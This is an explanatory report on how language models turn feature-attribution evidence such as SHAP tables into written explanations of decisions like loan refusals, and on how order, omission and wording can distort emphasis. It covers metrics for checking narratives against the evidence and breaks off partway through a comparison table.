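# Using language models to write explanations from structured evidence: what fluency adds and how emphasis can be distorted

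## How structured evidence becomes a written explanation

Explainable AI is machine learning research that tries to show why a model gave a particular output. Most of its tools produce structured evidence rather than ordinary language. This evidence comes in a fixed form, as a table, ranked list, set of scores or graph, usually with a number for how much each item matters. A data scientist can work with that, but a person whose loan a bank has just refused generally cannot. *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens, 2026) points out that Article 86 of the European Union's AI Act gives people affected by certain high-risk systems, including credit scoring, a right to a "clear and meaningful explanation" of the system's role in the decision.

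Developers increasingly give the evidence to a large language model, the synthesis model, which writes an explanation called the narrative. The synthesis model did not make the prediction and has only its prompt and training to draw on. A narrative is far easier to read than a table of scores, but the order of the factors and the space given to each convey importance, whether or not anyone intends it. A reader can therefore get the wrong idea of what drove the decision even when every fact in the narrative is correct. How this happens depends on the form of the evidence and how it is turned into text.

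### The evidence

A feature attribution method gives each input a signed number for its contribution to a prediction. The table below shows the result for an invented loan applicant. The credit model's base value, its expected prediction with no information about the applicant, is a default risk of 0.30. The prediction rises to 0.60 when all four inputs are known, and the bank refuses the loan.

| Input | Contribution to predicted risk | Share of total weight |
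|---|---|---|
| Loan length (long) | +0.24 | 57% |
| Account balance (low) | +0.07 | 17% |
| Credit history (no missed payments) | −0.06 | 14% |
| Savings (small) | +0.05 | 12% |

The contributions account for the full difference between the two predictions: 0.30 + 0.24 + 0.07 − 0.06 + 0.05 = 0.60. An input's evidence weight is the importance the tool gives it, which here is the size of its contribution, ignoring its sign. Loan length has more weight than the other three inputs combined. Credit history is counterevidence, an item that pushed against the result.

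Numbers of this kind usually come from SHAP, a method that Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, built on the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff fairly among players. In SHAP the inputs are the players and the prediction is the payoff. The SHAP value of input *i* is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

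where *F* is the set of all inputs, *S* is any group of them that leaves out *i*, and *v(S)* is the prediction one would expect on knowing only the inputs in *S*. The bracket holds the change in that expectation when *i* joins the group. The fraction weights the changes so that the result is an average over every order in which one could reveal the inputs.

Four inputs can be learned in 24 different orders. Suppose that learning the loan length raises the expected risk by 0.20 when it comes first, by 0.22 on average when it comes second, by 0.26 when it comes third and by 0.28 when it comes last. Each position is equally common among the 24 orders, so the SHAP value is the simple average of these four numbers, 0.24. Averaging is necessary because inputs interact. For example, a long loan may be more worrying if we already know the borrower has little in the bank.

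That the contributions add up to the prediction is a general property, which Lundberg and Lee call local accuracy:

$$f(x) = \phi_0 + \sum_i \phi_i$$

Here φ₀ is the base value. They proved that only one attribution of this additive form satisfies local accuracy and two other properties: an absent input receives zero, and an input's attribution does not fall if the model changes so that the input contributes at least as much as before in every combination of the other inputs.

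The proof does not settle what "knowing only the inputs in *S*" means, and the contributions depend heavily on how this is interpreted. One can fill in the unknown inputs with typical values, ignoring what is already known, or with values that are likely given the known ones. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of the mathematics, note that the two choices agree only when the inputs are independent of one another. Loan length and loan amount, for instance, are probably not independent. They also cite a comparison of six attribution methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. A contribution is also not a causal effect by default, so the +0.24 does not mean that a shorter loan would cut the predicted risk by 0.24. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026)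 makes a harsher criticism, presenting constructed models in which an input that matters to the prediction gets a SHAP score of exactly zero while inputs that do not matter get nonzero scores.

A narrative can match its table perfectly and still mislead readers about the model if the table itself is misleading. *How good is my story?* (Ichmoukhamedov, Hinns and Martens, 2024) separates the two problems by using "faithfulness" narrowly, to mean agreement between the narrative and the material that the synthesis model received. Whether that material accurately describes the predicting model is a separate question, and improving the writing cannot settle it.

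Researchers who study the inside of language models produce another kind of structured evidence, the attribution graph. It shows the internal features that contributed to one output and the weighted links between them. A synthesis model can write an explanation from a graph as readily as from a table.

### From prediction to prose

Van den Bulck and colleagues worked with real records of loan applications from 1970s Germany. One of their applicants resembles the invented one, and loan length again ranks first among the inputs. A random forest, a model that pools the votes of many decision trees, put this applicant's probability of being a bad credit risk at 70%. A probability of 25% or more meant refusal. Code then computed a SHAP value for each input, sorted the inputs by absolute SHAP value, and kept the top three.

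Choosing which evidence to cut is the first editorial decision, made before any language model sees the evidence. Some cutting is hard to avoid. *Saliency Map Verbalization* (2022), a study of how to put a text classifier's highlighted words into sentences, warns that a full translation of the scores is too wordy to help anyone. Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues tried giving the synthesis model the full SHAP table and settled on the top four rows for brevity. After a cut, though, the remaining contributions no longer add up to the full change. Dropping savings from the invented applicant's table leaves contributions that explain a rise of 0.25, when the actual rise was 0.30. That is harmless with one small row missing, but with a dozen or more missing, a reader can't tell whether the remaining three account for most of the decision or little of it.

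Next comes the prompt. The one that Van den Bulck and colleagues used opens with the goal and then has five parts:

- a description of the dataset and of what the model predicts
- a short account of what a SHAP value is
- the applicant's profile, with every input's value, the average or distribution among accepted applicants, the predicted probability and the threshold
- the three top inputs with their SHAP values
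- the writing task and its rules

The writer needs the profile because a SHAP value means little on its own. *From XAI to Stories* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an energy forecast with the entry "lag_1: +0.23". A writer can use this entry only after learning that lag_1 is last week's electricity use and that last week's use was high. Calling it high requires a comparison, which the designer has to choose. Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues supplied averages over the whole training set, while Van den Bulck and colleagues supplied figures for accepted applicants only, which they thought more relevant to someone who had just been refused. The profile also lists all the inputs, while the SHAP table lists three, so the writer sees material that the attribution step had filtered out.

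The rules given to the model matter at least as much as the data. Van den Bulck and colleagues asked for at most 250 words of connected prose, addressed to the applicant, with advice on what to do next. They forbade the synthesis model to print any SHAP value, so it had to convey ranking and direction in words. Other designers keep the figures. The sample narrative about a house price in *Explingo* (Zytek, Pido and colleagues, 2024) attributes about $16,400 to the living area and about $16,200 to the second floor, so any reader can see that the two are nearly equal. The ban on SHAP values is reasonable for loans, because +0.135 of default probability means less to an applicant than dollars do to a house buyer. But under the ban, the explanation can show how much each factor weighed only through order, space and words of degree.

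The synthesis model in the German case, Claude Sonnet 4.6, did this rather well. Its narrative opens with the 70%, then calls the 48-month loan the "single strongest driver" of the refusal, against an average of around 18 months among approved applicants. It ranks the account balance second and covers credit history, which had lowered the risk, in a separate paragraph with the phrase "slightly offset". Van den Bulck and colleagues scored the text as fully correct on ranks, directions and values. However, the closing advice adds a fourth input, the size of the loan, noting that it was nearly double the average among approved applicants. This is true and may be useful to the applicant, but it comes from the profile, and the synthesis model had no SHAP value for judging how much the loan size had mattered.

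### Wording an explanation and inventing one

People use language models for explanation in three quite different ways, and the outputs can look identical.

When a language model answers a question and then gives its reasons, researchers call those reasons a self-generated rationale. The rationale may or may not reflect the computation behind the answer, and there is no separate record to check it against. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) compares these rationales with a more constrained alternative, in which an attribution method first finds the passages of the input that most influenced the answer and fixed templates then turn those passages into sentences.

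A language model can also guess why another model made a decision. Martens, Hinns and colleagues (2023), in *Tell Me a Story! Narrative-Driven XAI with Large Language Models*, used such guesses as a baseline. They gave GPT-4 the input, the prediction and a description of the features, but no output from any explanation tool, and called the results LLMstories. In one example, an image classifier had labelled a picture of a lighthouse as a missile. GPT-4 suggested, as most people would, that the tower's long thin shape had misled the classifier.

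The remaining use is putting another tool's output into words. Martens and colleagues ran a counterfactual test on the same picture, blurring one part at a time to see whether the label changed. Blurring the cloud changed it. Given that result, GPT-4 wrote that the cloud beside the lighthouse might resemble the trail of a missile launch. The resemblance is still conjecture, but the choice of the cloud is based on an experiment on the classifier. This report covers only this use, because it is the only one where the evidence exists separately from the prose and can be compared with it.

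Readers can't tell from the quality of the writing whether an explanation is based on evidence about the inner workings of the model being explained. Lukassen and colleagues had three language models write 660 explanations of forecasts of a household's electricity use, some with SHAP values or the output of a similar method in the prompt and some without attributions. Two language models, GPT-4 and DeepSeek-R1, then graded the texts from 1 to 5, although DeepSeek-R1 had also written some of them. The average was 4.28 with SHAP and 4.24 without attributions, and the attributions made a reliable difference only to how useful the text would be to an expert. A language model can make sensible guesses about household electricity, such as that people heat their homes in winter, and the forecasts covered only three separate weeks, so the gap may well be wider elsewhere.

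### Descriptions and narratives

Even with the evidence in hand there is more than one way to write it up. *GraphXAIN* (2024), a paper on explaining models that work on networks, separates an XAI description, which presents the relevant features in a static, fact-based way without context, from an XAI narrative, a structured and story-like account of the prediction. For the invented applicant a description might run:

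> The predicted risk is 0.60. Loan length contributed +0.24, account balance +0.07, credit history −0.06 and savings +0.05.

A narrative might run:

> The main reason for the refusal is the length of the loan, since a lot can go wrong over so many years. A low balance and small savings added slightly to the risk, and a clean repayment record reduced it slightly.

Cedro and Martens (2026), in *On the Importance and Evaluation of Narrativity in Natural Language AI Explanations*, list four properties of narrative explanations: continuous structure, cause-and-effect links, fluency and varied vocabulary. In their view, a list of contributions leaves readers to piece the story together themselves, when an explanation should do that for them.

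The narrative does spare them that work, but it also changes the content. It replaces four numbers with "the main reason" and "a little", and it adds a remark about many years that nothing in the table supports. Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues call such additions assumptions and do not treat them as faults. Their prompt asks the model to suggest briefly why each feature might have had its effect. A narrative also puts the features in a sequence, whereas SHAP values average over every possible order. In the sample narrative that Cedro and Martens print for another loan applicant, the model "starts by looking at the requested credit amount", and the applicant's age then acts as a counterweight, although the two contributions were nearly equal in size (+0.13 and −0.12).

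### From templates to prompts

Computer programs generated explanations from structured evidence before large language models existed. Over time, control over what an explanation emphasizes has moved from program code to the model that writes the sentences.

In *Towards making NLG a voice for interpretable Machine Learning* (2018), Forrest, Sripada and colleagues used templates to generate text from the same German credit data. Their evidence came from LIME, an attribution method that fits a simple linear model around the case at hand. Code ordered the sentences from the most influential input to the least and calculated the percentages, so the emphasis could hardly go wrong. In one text, 81% of the total influence was towards refusal and 19% towards approval, and the overdrawn current account alone made up 40% of the decision. The prose was stiff, however, and Forrest and colleagues concluded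 that it overloaded the reader by covering all nine inputs.

A few years later Burton, Al Moubayed and Enshaei, in *Natural Language Explanations for Machine Learning Classification Decisions*, trained two small language models, T5 and BART, to write the explanations. Eight computer scientists wrote 700 summaries of attribution charts for the training data, but only 469 passed a manual check, so the task is not trivial for people either. The researchers replaced the feature names with placeholders such as F4 and had code restore them afterwards, partly to help the models apply what they had learned from one dataset to the next. This also meant that the models could not draw on what usually matters for a loan or a wine. Across eight versions of BART, between 25% and 42% of the sentences that the researchers checked contained an error or made no sense. Sentences naming the top features were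 fairly reliable, but in every version, nearly half or more of the sentences that referred loosely to groups, such as "all the remaining features", were wrong.

Larger models made the special training unnecessary. Martens and colleagues prompted GPT-4 to write explanations they called SHAPstories. They gave it the value and SHAP value of every feature and asked for a plausible, fluent story of at most eight sentences about the most important features, with a summary at the end. In Forrest and colleagues' system, code had fixed the order of the inputs. Here GPT-4 chose which inputs to mention and in what order, and it could follow the prompt's instruction well or badly. In surveys, most lay readers found the stories convincing. However, the story in the paper's loan example has the applicant living in "their own house", while the table beside it lists the housing as rented.

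In Explingo, code first sorts the features by the size of their SHAP contributions and keeps the largest few. A prompted language model, the Narrator, receives each feature's name, value and contribution as a triple and writes a narrative, following the style of three to five hand-written examples supplied by the user. A second prompted language model, the Grader, scores each narrative for accuracy, completeness and fluency, while a word count determines the conciseness score. If a narrative scores too low, the system can show the original chart instead.

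More recent designs divide the work among several language-model agents or draw on several explanation tools at once. He and Martens (2026), in *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives*, note that an earlier four-agent system automated the whole process but had no agent for finding and fixing faults in the text. Simonae, Marcon and Casanova, in *Bridging AI and Ethics*, give one language model both the SHAP and LIME results for a refused credit application and instruct it to merge them into a coherent account and add advice. Since two attribution methods often rank the same inputs differently, someone or something has to decide which ranking the merged text will follow. Simonae and colleagues avoid the worst cases by having the language model write only when the evidence about the single decision agrees with the evidence about the model as a whole.

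## What counts as an emphasis error

The prose can depart from whichever ranking a system uses, even when every figure is correct. *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* gives a small example from a narrative about whether a student would pass an exam. The synthesis model presented the four most important inputs in order of their SHAP values, but it introduced the fourth and least important, past failures, with "most critically". A second language model then read the text and listed the ranking it conveyed, with past failures second.

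This is an emphasis error, a mismatch between the importance the narrative conveys for an item (its emphasis) and the item's evidence weight. Here, the phrase "most critically" could itself be called false, but often the narrative contains no such phrase and every stated fact is correct.

### Three accurate accounts of one refusal

For the invented loan applicant, loan length contributed +0.24, the low account balance +0.07, the record of no missed payments −0.06 and the small savings +0.05. Narrative A keeps these weights:

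> The model put the risk of default at 60%, and the bank refused the loan. The length of the loan outweighed the other three factors combined. A low account balance raised the risk a little, a record with no missed payments lowered it a little, and small savings raised it slightly.

Narrative B opens with savings, leaves loan length until last and omits the repayment record:

> The model put the risk of default at 60%, and the bank refused the loan. The applicant has only small savings to fall back on if something goes wrong, which raised the risk. The account balance is low, which raised it too. The loan is long, which also raised it.

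Narrative C covers all four items in the right order, but calls each of them a major factor:

> The model estimated a 60% risk of default, and the bank refused the loan. The length of the loan and the low account balance were major factors that raised the risk. The record with no missed payments was a major factor in the applicant's favour, and the small savings were a major factor against.

Everything in B is correct. The savings are small, and they did raise the risk. But an applicant who reads only B will probably conclude that low savings were the main reason for the refusal, and may spend a year saving before applying again for the same long loan. B also gives the impression that all four inputs raised the risk, when one of them lowered it.

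C is harder to fault because whether it contains a false statement depends on what "major" means, and the table gives no threshold for that. One could defend the word even for savings, which have 12% of the total weight. But loan length has almost five times the weight of savings, and only their order in C separates them.

### How prose conveys importance

A writer can convey importance in at least six ways: by selecting items, ordering them, giving some more space than others, using words of degree such as "slightly" or "decisive", adopting a certain tone, and using connectives that present one item as the cause of another.

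Researchers who study the news have long treated the first few of these together. In *Framing*, Entman (1993) defined framing as selecting some aspects of a perceived reality and making them more salient (noticeable, meaningful or memorable) to promote a particular view of what the problem is, what caused it or what to do about it. Writers can make something salient through placement, repetition or links to familiar symbols, and Entman thought that what a frame omits may matter as much as what it includes. B does several of these things at once by dropping the repayment record, putting savings first and spending 19 words on them, compared with 14 on the loan length.

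Words of degree are the most direct channel for emphasis, and they can contradict the others. Another narrative from He and Martens describes the father's job as the most influential factor in a student's result, and then as having "slightly boosted" the chance of passing. They also found wording that was vague rather than wrong. In a narrative about a football award, one factor "slightly" improved the odds and the next gave a "minor" boost. The order matched the SHAP table, but the language models they used to recover the ranking sometimes got it wrong, understandably, because neither word is clearly stronger than the other.

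Tone is a less explicit form of emphasis. In B, "only" and "if something goes wrong" add worry about savings but not about the other two items. Some items stand out with little emphasis. Entman points out that even a single mention in an obscure part of a text can be highly salient if it fits what the reader already believes. Many people believe that lenders care about savings, so they may remember even a brief remark about savings.

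Connectives can also add claims that the table doesn't support. Changing "the savings are small and the loan is long" to "the savings are small, so the long loan is risky" makes savings part of the reason why loan length counted, but the table contains no links between the inputs. The two inputs may well interact in the model, but SHAP has already divided any joint effect between them, so you can't see it in the individual numbers.

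Cedro and Martens treat cause-and-effect links as part of a good narrative, and one of their quality measures rewards phrases from a list of 19, including "due to" and "as a result". A causal phrase that connects an input to the prediction is usually harmless, because the attribution roughly describes that connection. A causal phrase that connects two inputs to each other adds a claim that isn't in the attribution. In their sample narrative, an applicant's young age lowers the predicted risk and then, "building on that shift", the fact that the applicant rents lowers it further, although SHAP only gave each input its own number.

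### Other kinds of error

An emphasis error differs from the mistakes people usually look for in machine-written text. The table has an example of each for the invented applicant.

| Kind of error | Example sentence | What is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Invented fact | "The applicant recently lost their job." | The evidence contains nothing about employment. |
| Sign error | "The record with no missed payments raised the risk." | It lowered the risk. |
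| Wrong value | "A high account balance raised the risk a little." | The balance is low. |
| Emphasis error | "Small savings raised the risk, as did the low balance and the long loan." | The item with most of the weight comes last, as an afterthought. |

Checking a single statement against the evidence can reveal an invented fact, a sign error or a wrong value. Emphasis is relative, so finding an emphasis error means comparing how the text treats several items, including any it leaves out. Van den Bulck and colleagues therefore score ranks separately from directions and values, and also record whether each of the top inputs appears at all. A narrative can state every value and direction correctly but still put the inputs in the wrong order or leave some out.

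The categories can overlap. "Small savings were the main reason for the refusal" is a false statement about rank as well as an emphasis error. Real narratives can also contain several kinds of error at once. *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (Pratama and Tseng, 2026) examines one such case by hand. An applicant with an income of $92,000 had asked to borrow $92,000 for a business venture, and the credit model put the risk of default at 94%. The size of the loan contributed +0.33, nearly three times as much as the next input. A small language model with 2.7 billion parameters received the top contributions and wrote a fluent rationale that never mentioned the size of the loan but described the venture as "a unique factor that sets this case apart". The rationale also had three sign errors, including one for the venture, which had lowered the predicted risk. Correcting the signs would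 not have fixed the omission of the loan's size, the most important input.

This was one narrative by a weak model, and Pratama and Tseng make clear that one example doesn't show how often such failures occur. Stronger models make fewer plain mistakes. Cases with no plain mistake therefore matter more, because a reader or an automatic fact-checker has less to catch.

### Why true sentences can mislead

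The argument that a narrative can mislead with true sentences has three premises:

1. Readers infer how much each item mattered from its place, the space it gets and the wording around it.
2. The synthesis model chooses the place, the space and the wording.
3. Its choices depend partly on things other than the evidence weights.

If all three are true, some narratives will mislead readers about what mattered even though each sentence is true. The conclusion also requires that readers have no better source for the weights, because someone who sees the table beside the text, or figures in the text itself, can correct the impression.

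In *Logic and Conversation*, the philosopher Paul Grice (1975) gives an account of how people make the inferences in the first premise. He imagines someone asking how a mutual friend is getting on in a new job at a bank, and being told that the friend likes his colleagues and hasn't been to prison yet. The speaker has not said that the friend is dishonest, but the hearer may well conclude that the speaker was suggesting it. Grice calls such a suggestion an implicature. To work one out, the hearer assumes that the speaker is cooperating. For Grice this means giving as much information as the exchange requires and no more, saying only what one believes and has evidence for, being relevant, and being clear, brief and orderly.

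A reader of narrative B can reason in the same way. The applicant wants to know why the bank refused the loan, so the reader expects an orderly writer to start with the main reason. Because B starts with savings, the reader concludes that savings were the main reason. The reader also expects a writer who gives all the required information to mention anything in the applicant's favour, and so presumes there was nothing. Both conclusions are false, though B states neither. Grice noted that "what is said may be true" while what the speaker implicates may be false, and that a speaker who quietly breaks one of these rules is liable to mislead. Too much detail can also mislead, because hearers may think the excess has some particular point.

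The first premise depends on whether readers presume that the writer is cooperating, and most readers of a polite, well-organised letter from a bank probably do. Grice's definition of implicature refers to what the speaker thinks, and a synthesis model may not think anything of the kind, but the premise does not depend on this.

Evidence that presentation changes judgements is much older than language models. Entman cites an experiment by the psychologists Kahneman and Tversky, who asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease that would otherwise kill 600. When the first programme was described as saving 200 people, 72% chose it over the second, which was a gamble. When it was described as leaving 400 to die, which is the same outcome, 22% did. The experiment tested the wording of gains and losses, not the order or length of reasons, so we can't infer from it how far narrative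 B would shift an applicant's beliefs. The first premise is about what readers tend to do, and Entman warns that a frame in a text may not influence them, since they bring their own beliefs.

The second premise is true of most current systems, but not of the older ones in which code and templates fixed the order. A sorted table in the prompt is a weaker control because the synthesis model can still regroup the items and choose the adjectives.

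A result in He and Martens supports the third premise. They started with 100 narratives and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 revise them twice, using feedback on any errors in rank, direction or value. In one version of the system, another agent also commented on how well the text flowed, and might suggest, for example, putting similar factors next to each other. The share of correct ranks in that version fell from 0.905 to 0.860, while the share of correct directions rose from 0.958 to 0.980 and the share of correct values from 0.990 to 0.998. In an otherwise similar version without the flow agent, the share of correct ranks rose to 0.960. Some of the reported errors were mistakes by the model that extracted the ranks, but the comparison suggests that improving the flow of a text can make its ranking of the evidence less accurate. Language models also have their own tendencies in what they emphasize.

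Human writers have the same problem. Entman argued that journalists can follow the rules of objective reporting and still convey a dominant frame that keeps most readers from making a balanced assessment. Entman also criticised researchers who only counted positive and negative statements in the news, because this treats every statement as equally salient. A fact-checker that checks a narrative sentence by sentence has the same weakness and would pass both A and B.

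### Objections

Every explanation has to leave things out, so a narrative may not be at fault for emphasising some causes over others. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2017), a review of social science research on explanation, describes how people select a few causes according to the question asked. The question often contains a contrast, such as why the bank refused this applicant rather than approving them, and the relevant causes are those that make the difference. Visual explanations also emphasise some things over others. A bar chart sorted by size, for example, emphasises its top bar, and *Explainable AI* (Miller, Howe and Sonenberg, 2017) argues that visual explanations should follow Grice's rules too. These rules can't settle every choice because they often conflict, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paul Grice* points out. A writer who has to be both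 informative and brief must give up some of one for the other.

The definition compares emphasis with evidence weight rather than with a neutral ideal because selecting items is not an error in itself. If code keeps the four largest of seventeen contributions and the narrative makes this clear, readers need not be misled. In Pratama and Tseng's system, the top four carried 72.3% of an applicant's total weight on average, so saying that they made up "about three quarters" of the influence would give readers a fair idea of how much was left out. An error occurs when readers assume that the writer selected or ordered items by weight but the writer did not.

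A stronger objection is that weight may be the wrong criterion. Suppose the invented applicant is buying a house and can't afford the payments on a shorter loan. They can then do little about the largest contribution, and might reasonably prefer to hear about savings first. An applicant whose age counted most against them can't change it at all. Miller quotes the philosopher Hesslow's view that what people select "are essentially questions", and that relevance then determines the choice of causes. "Why did the bank refuse?" and "What could I change?" can have different answers.

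The best reply is that the narrative can use another criterion if it declares it. Grice observed that a speaker can cancel an implicature by adding a clause. Narrative B could begin, "The length of the loan counted most. The points below start with what the applicant can most easily change." Savings could then come first without suggesting that they mattered most, and one could judge the rest of the text by how easily the applicant can change each item. The declaration has to be prominent, though. Entman distinguishes between scattering a few opposing facts through a story and challenging its dominant frame, and a note at the bottom of B would probably only add a scattered fact. A declared criterion also needs its own evidence. SHAP values don't measure how easily the applicant can change something, or what would happen if they did.

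This second gap leads to a broader complaint that attribution numbers are too unreliable to serve as a standard. *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation* (Ragodos, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 150 business papers that used SHAP or LIME. In 42% of them, researchers treated the explanations as evidence about the world, such as what customers want, when the methods only describe a model. To show the danger, Ragodos and colleagues simulated loan decisions with known rules and trained a neural network to predict them. For one married applicant, SHAP ranked his lack of late payments first and gave being married a negative contribution. Under the true rules, credit score mattered most and being married helped slightly.

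The mismatch is partly a matter of what SHAP measures. In a linear model with independent inputs, the SHAP value of input *j* is

$$\phi_j = \beta_j\,(x_j - \bar{x}_j)$$

where β is the effect of a one-unit increase in the input, *x* is the applicant's value and *x̄* is the average value. An input with a large effect gets a contribution near zero if the applicant is close to average on it. John had no late payments in a simulation where the average was about 12, so he was far from average on that input. "The absence of late payments counted most in this decision" could therefore be a fair description of the model's output, while "late payments matter most for getting a loan" would be false. A narrative that moves from the first to the second has gone wrong even if it keeps every rank.

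Attribution methods can also rank the same inputs differently. In Pratama and Tseng's credit model, SHAP and LIME shared eight of their ten most important inputs overall, but LIME's top input ranked eleventh under SHAP. An earlier default on the applicant's record ranked sixteenth of seventeen under SHAP, although it clearly affected decisions through the loan's credit grade, which partly reflects it. A notice that omits the default could therefore mislead readers about the decision even if it describes the model accurately.

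These are good reasons to doubt some tables, but the synthesis model still shouldn't depart from those tables. It has no independent access to the credit model, so it can't determine which numbers to correct, and a reader can't tell a correction from an accident. Keeping the weights at least makes the narrative traceable to a named method that others can criticise. If two methods agree on which inputs matter but disagree on the order, the narrative should reflect that, perhaps by calling them "the main factors, in no particular order", so that its emphasis is no more precise than the evidence.

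The same principle applies to near-ties. In narrative A, credit history comes before savings because its weight is 0.06 and that of savings is 0.05. Swapping them would change the ranking but mislead nobody, and a writer might sensibly put savings next to the account balance. Moving savings ahead of loan length would mislead readers, because loan length has a weight of 0.24. A useful definition of an emphasis error must therefore depend on the size of the gap between weights, not just the number of items out of place.

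Near-ties can also produce errors unrelated to order. Cedro and Martens give another narrative about a loan applicant whose requested credit amount raised the predicted risk only slightly more than their age lowered it. The narrative puts the two in the correct order but describes the credit amount as having "the most significant influence", while age only "slightly reduced the risk". The model had classed this applicant as a good risk, which is hard to understand from that account.

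## Measuring whether a narrative keeps the weights

Anyone with the table can see that narrative C overstates three of its four factors. But a bank that sends thousands of such letters can't have someone check each one, and code can't compare a paragraph with a table directly, so Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues have a language model turn the paragraph back into a table.

### Turning prose back into a table

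Their method has four steps:

1. The synthesis model writes a narrative from a SHAP table of the four most important inputs.
2. A second language model, the extraction model, reads the narrative. Its prompt describes the prediction task and lists the names and meanings of all the inputs. The prompt leaves out the SHAP values, so the extraction model can't copy the right answers.
3. For each input in the narrative, the extraction model records a rank (how important the narrative makes the input seem), a sign (whether it raised or lowered the prediction), a value if the text states one, and any added assumption about why the input had its effect.
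4. Code compares the ranks, signs and values with the table.

One of their narratives explains why a model gave a football team a 55% chance of winning a man-of-the-match award, and lists the team's two goals as one of the main reasons. For goals, the extraction model recorded the top rank, a positive sign, a value of 2 and the assumption that scoring is key to a team's performance. Code can check the rank, sign and value against the SHAP table, but not the assumption, because the table contains no general knowledge about football.

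Rank, sign and value accuracy all have the same formula:

$$XA = \frac{\sum_{x_j \neq \varnothing} \delta(x_j, x_j^*)}{n - n_\varnothing}$$

Here *X* stands for rank, sign or value, *x_j* is the extraction model's entry for input *j*, and *x_j\** is the correct entry. The function δ is 1 if the two match and 0 if they don't. The narrative mentions *n* inputs, and the calculation excludes the *n*_∅ of them for which there was nothing to extract, for example because the text mentions "many" fouls without giving a number.

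The method depends on how well the extraction model reads, so Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues tested it in two ways. They first shuffled the SHAP values among the inputs in 60 tables and had GPT-4o write narratives from the altered tables. When they compared the narratives with the original tables, the method flagged all 60 for errors in rank or sign. This suggests that the method catches gross errors. But shuffling usually misplaces several inputs at once, and one mismatch was enough for a flag, so the test doesn't show how often the method would catch a single misplaced input.

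They then tested for false alarms on 60 narratives that members of the research team had written from correct tables. The method flagged 8, but 7 of these had real mistakes or wording too ambiguous to settle a rank or direction. The researchers assumed the 52 unflagged narratives were correct, which makes 1 false alarm among 53 correct narratives. These samples are small, and even 60 successes out of 60 would be compatible with a miss rate of around 5%. The human writers' rank accuracy was between 0.94 and 0.97 over four runs, which gives an idea of what a good score is, since even careful people who know the rules don't reach 1.

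Later studies have adopted the method. Van den Bulck and colleagues chose an extraction model from a company whose models had written none of their narratives, because language models tend to favour text from their own family. They checked 100 extractions by hand and found 94 fully correct. Three of the six errors were in values, and the others were a wrong sign, a missed probability and a mistake about which inputs the narrative had presented as its top three. In *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives*, He and Martens put the extraction step inside a loop that revises faulty narratives. When they ran their extraction model again on the same 100 narratives, the number with errors changed from 31 to 30 and rank accuracy from 0.900 to 0.905. This happened even though they had set the model to be as repeatable as possible, so differences of half a percentage point between two systems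 mean little.

*Who Are You Explaining To?* (Musicco, Lombardi and colleagues, 2026) also compares narratives with the SHAP evidence, in this case narratives written for patients, clinicians and data scientists. One example shows why a checker has to read the whole text. A draft for a patient listed all the top factors under a heading about why the model had predicted a stroke, but hypertension and gender had pushed the prediction the other way. The heading caused the sign errors, so a checker that looked only at the lines below it could have missed them.

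### Scoring narratives B and C

Narrative B, which opens with savings and omits the repayment record, should give the following extraction:

| Item | Place in B | Place in the evidence | Direction | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Savings | 1 | 4 | correct | correct |
| Account balance | 2 | 2 | correct | correct |
| Loan length | 3 | 1 | correct | correct |
| Credit history | not mentioned | 3 | – | – |

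Sign accuracy is 1. So is value accuracy, if words such as "small" count as values, since the invented table gives no figures for the inputs themselves. Rank accuracy is 1/3, and that third is luck: B puts its three items in exactly the reverse order, and reversing an odd number of items leaves the middle one where it was. Kendall's tau, a standard statistic for comparing two rankings, handles this better. It takes every pair of items and counts how many pairs the two rankings put in the same order (*C*) and how many in opposite orders (*D*):

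$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{C + D}$$

A Kendall's tau of 1 means full agreement and −1 means full reversal. B has three pairs, all in the wrong order, so its tau is −1. Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues mention tau as a possible extension but do not use it.

None of these scores accounts for the missing repayment record. For that we need coverage, the share of the evidence that the narrative mentions. B mentions three of the four items, so its coverage by items is 0.75. Coverage by weight is the weight of the mentioned items divided by the weight of all items, which for B is 0.36/0.42 = 0.86.

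An applicant might find 86% rather generous, since B left out the repayment record, which has only 14% of the weight but is the only evidence in their favour. It would therefore make sense to calculate coverage separately for the items that pushed towards the result and those against it. B would then score 1 on the first and 0 on the second.

| Measure | Narrative B | Narrative C |
|---|---|---|
| Rank accuracy | 0.33 | 1 |
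| Sign accuracy | 1 | 1 |
| Value accuracy | 1 | 1 |
| Coverage by items | 0.75 | 1 |
| Coverage by weight | 0.86 | 1 |
| Kendall's tau | −1 | 1 |

Narrative C gets a perfect score on every measure, although it calls every item a major factor. To put a number on what is wrong with it, suppose that C gives each item the same space, and so a quarter of the emphasis. The evidence shares are 57%, 17%, 14% and 12%. The total variation distance between the two sets of shares is half the sum of the differences:

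$$TV = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i |e_i - w_i|$$

where *e* is an item's share of the emphasis and *w* its share of the evidence weight. For C the distance is 0.32, which means that 32% of the emphasis would have to move, all of it to loan length, before the two matched.

This calculation is an illustration. Total variation distance is not an established measure of emphasis, and the main difficulty is getting the shares. Counting words doesn't work, because Narrative A conveys the weights well but uses only 11 of its 36 words about the factors to explain that loan length outweighed the other three combined. By word count, A would be 0.27 from the evidence, hardly better than C. A proper measure would have to convert "outweighed the other three" and "a little" into quantities, and readers may disagree about those quantities.

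### Different errors with the same score

Rank accuracy is a crude measure even of order alone. If two items swap places, both are in the wrong position, so one mistake counts twice. Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues themselves warn about this. The score also doesn't reflect how much the two items differ in weight. The table below shows four ways of disturbing the correct order for the invented applicant.

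| Change to the order | Rank accuracy | Kendall's tau | Share of weight gaps reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit history and savings swap | 0.50 | 0.67 | 2% |
| Loan length and account balance swap | 0.50 | 0.67 | 29% |
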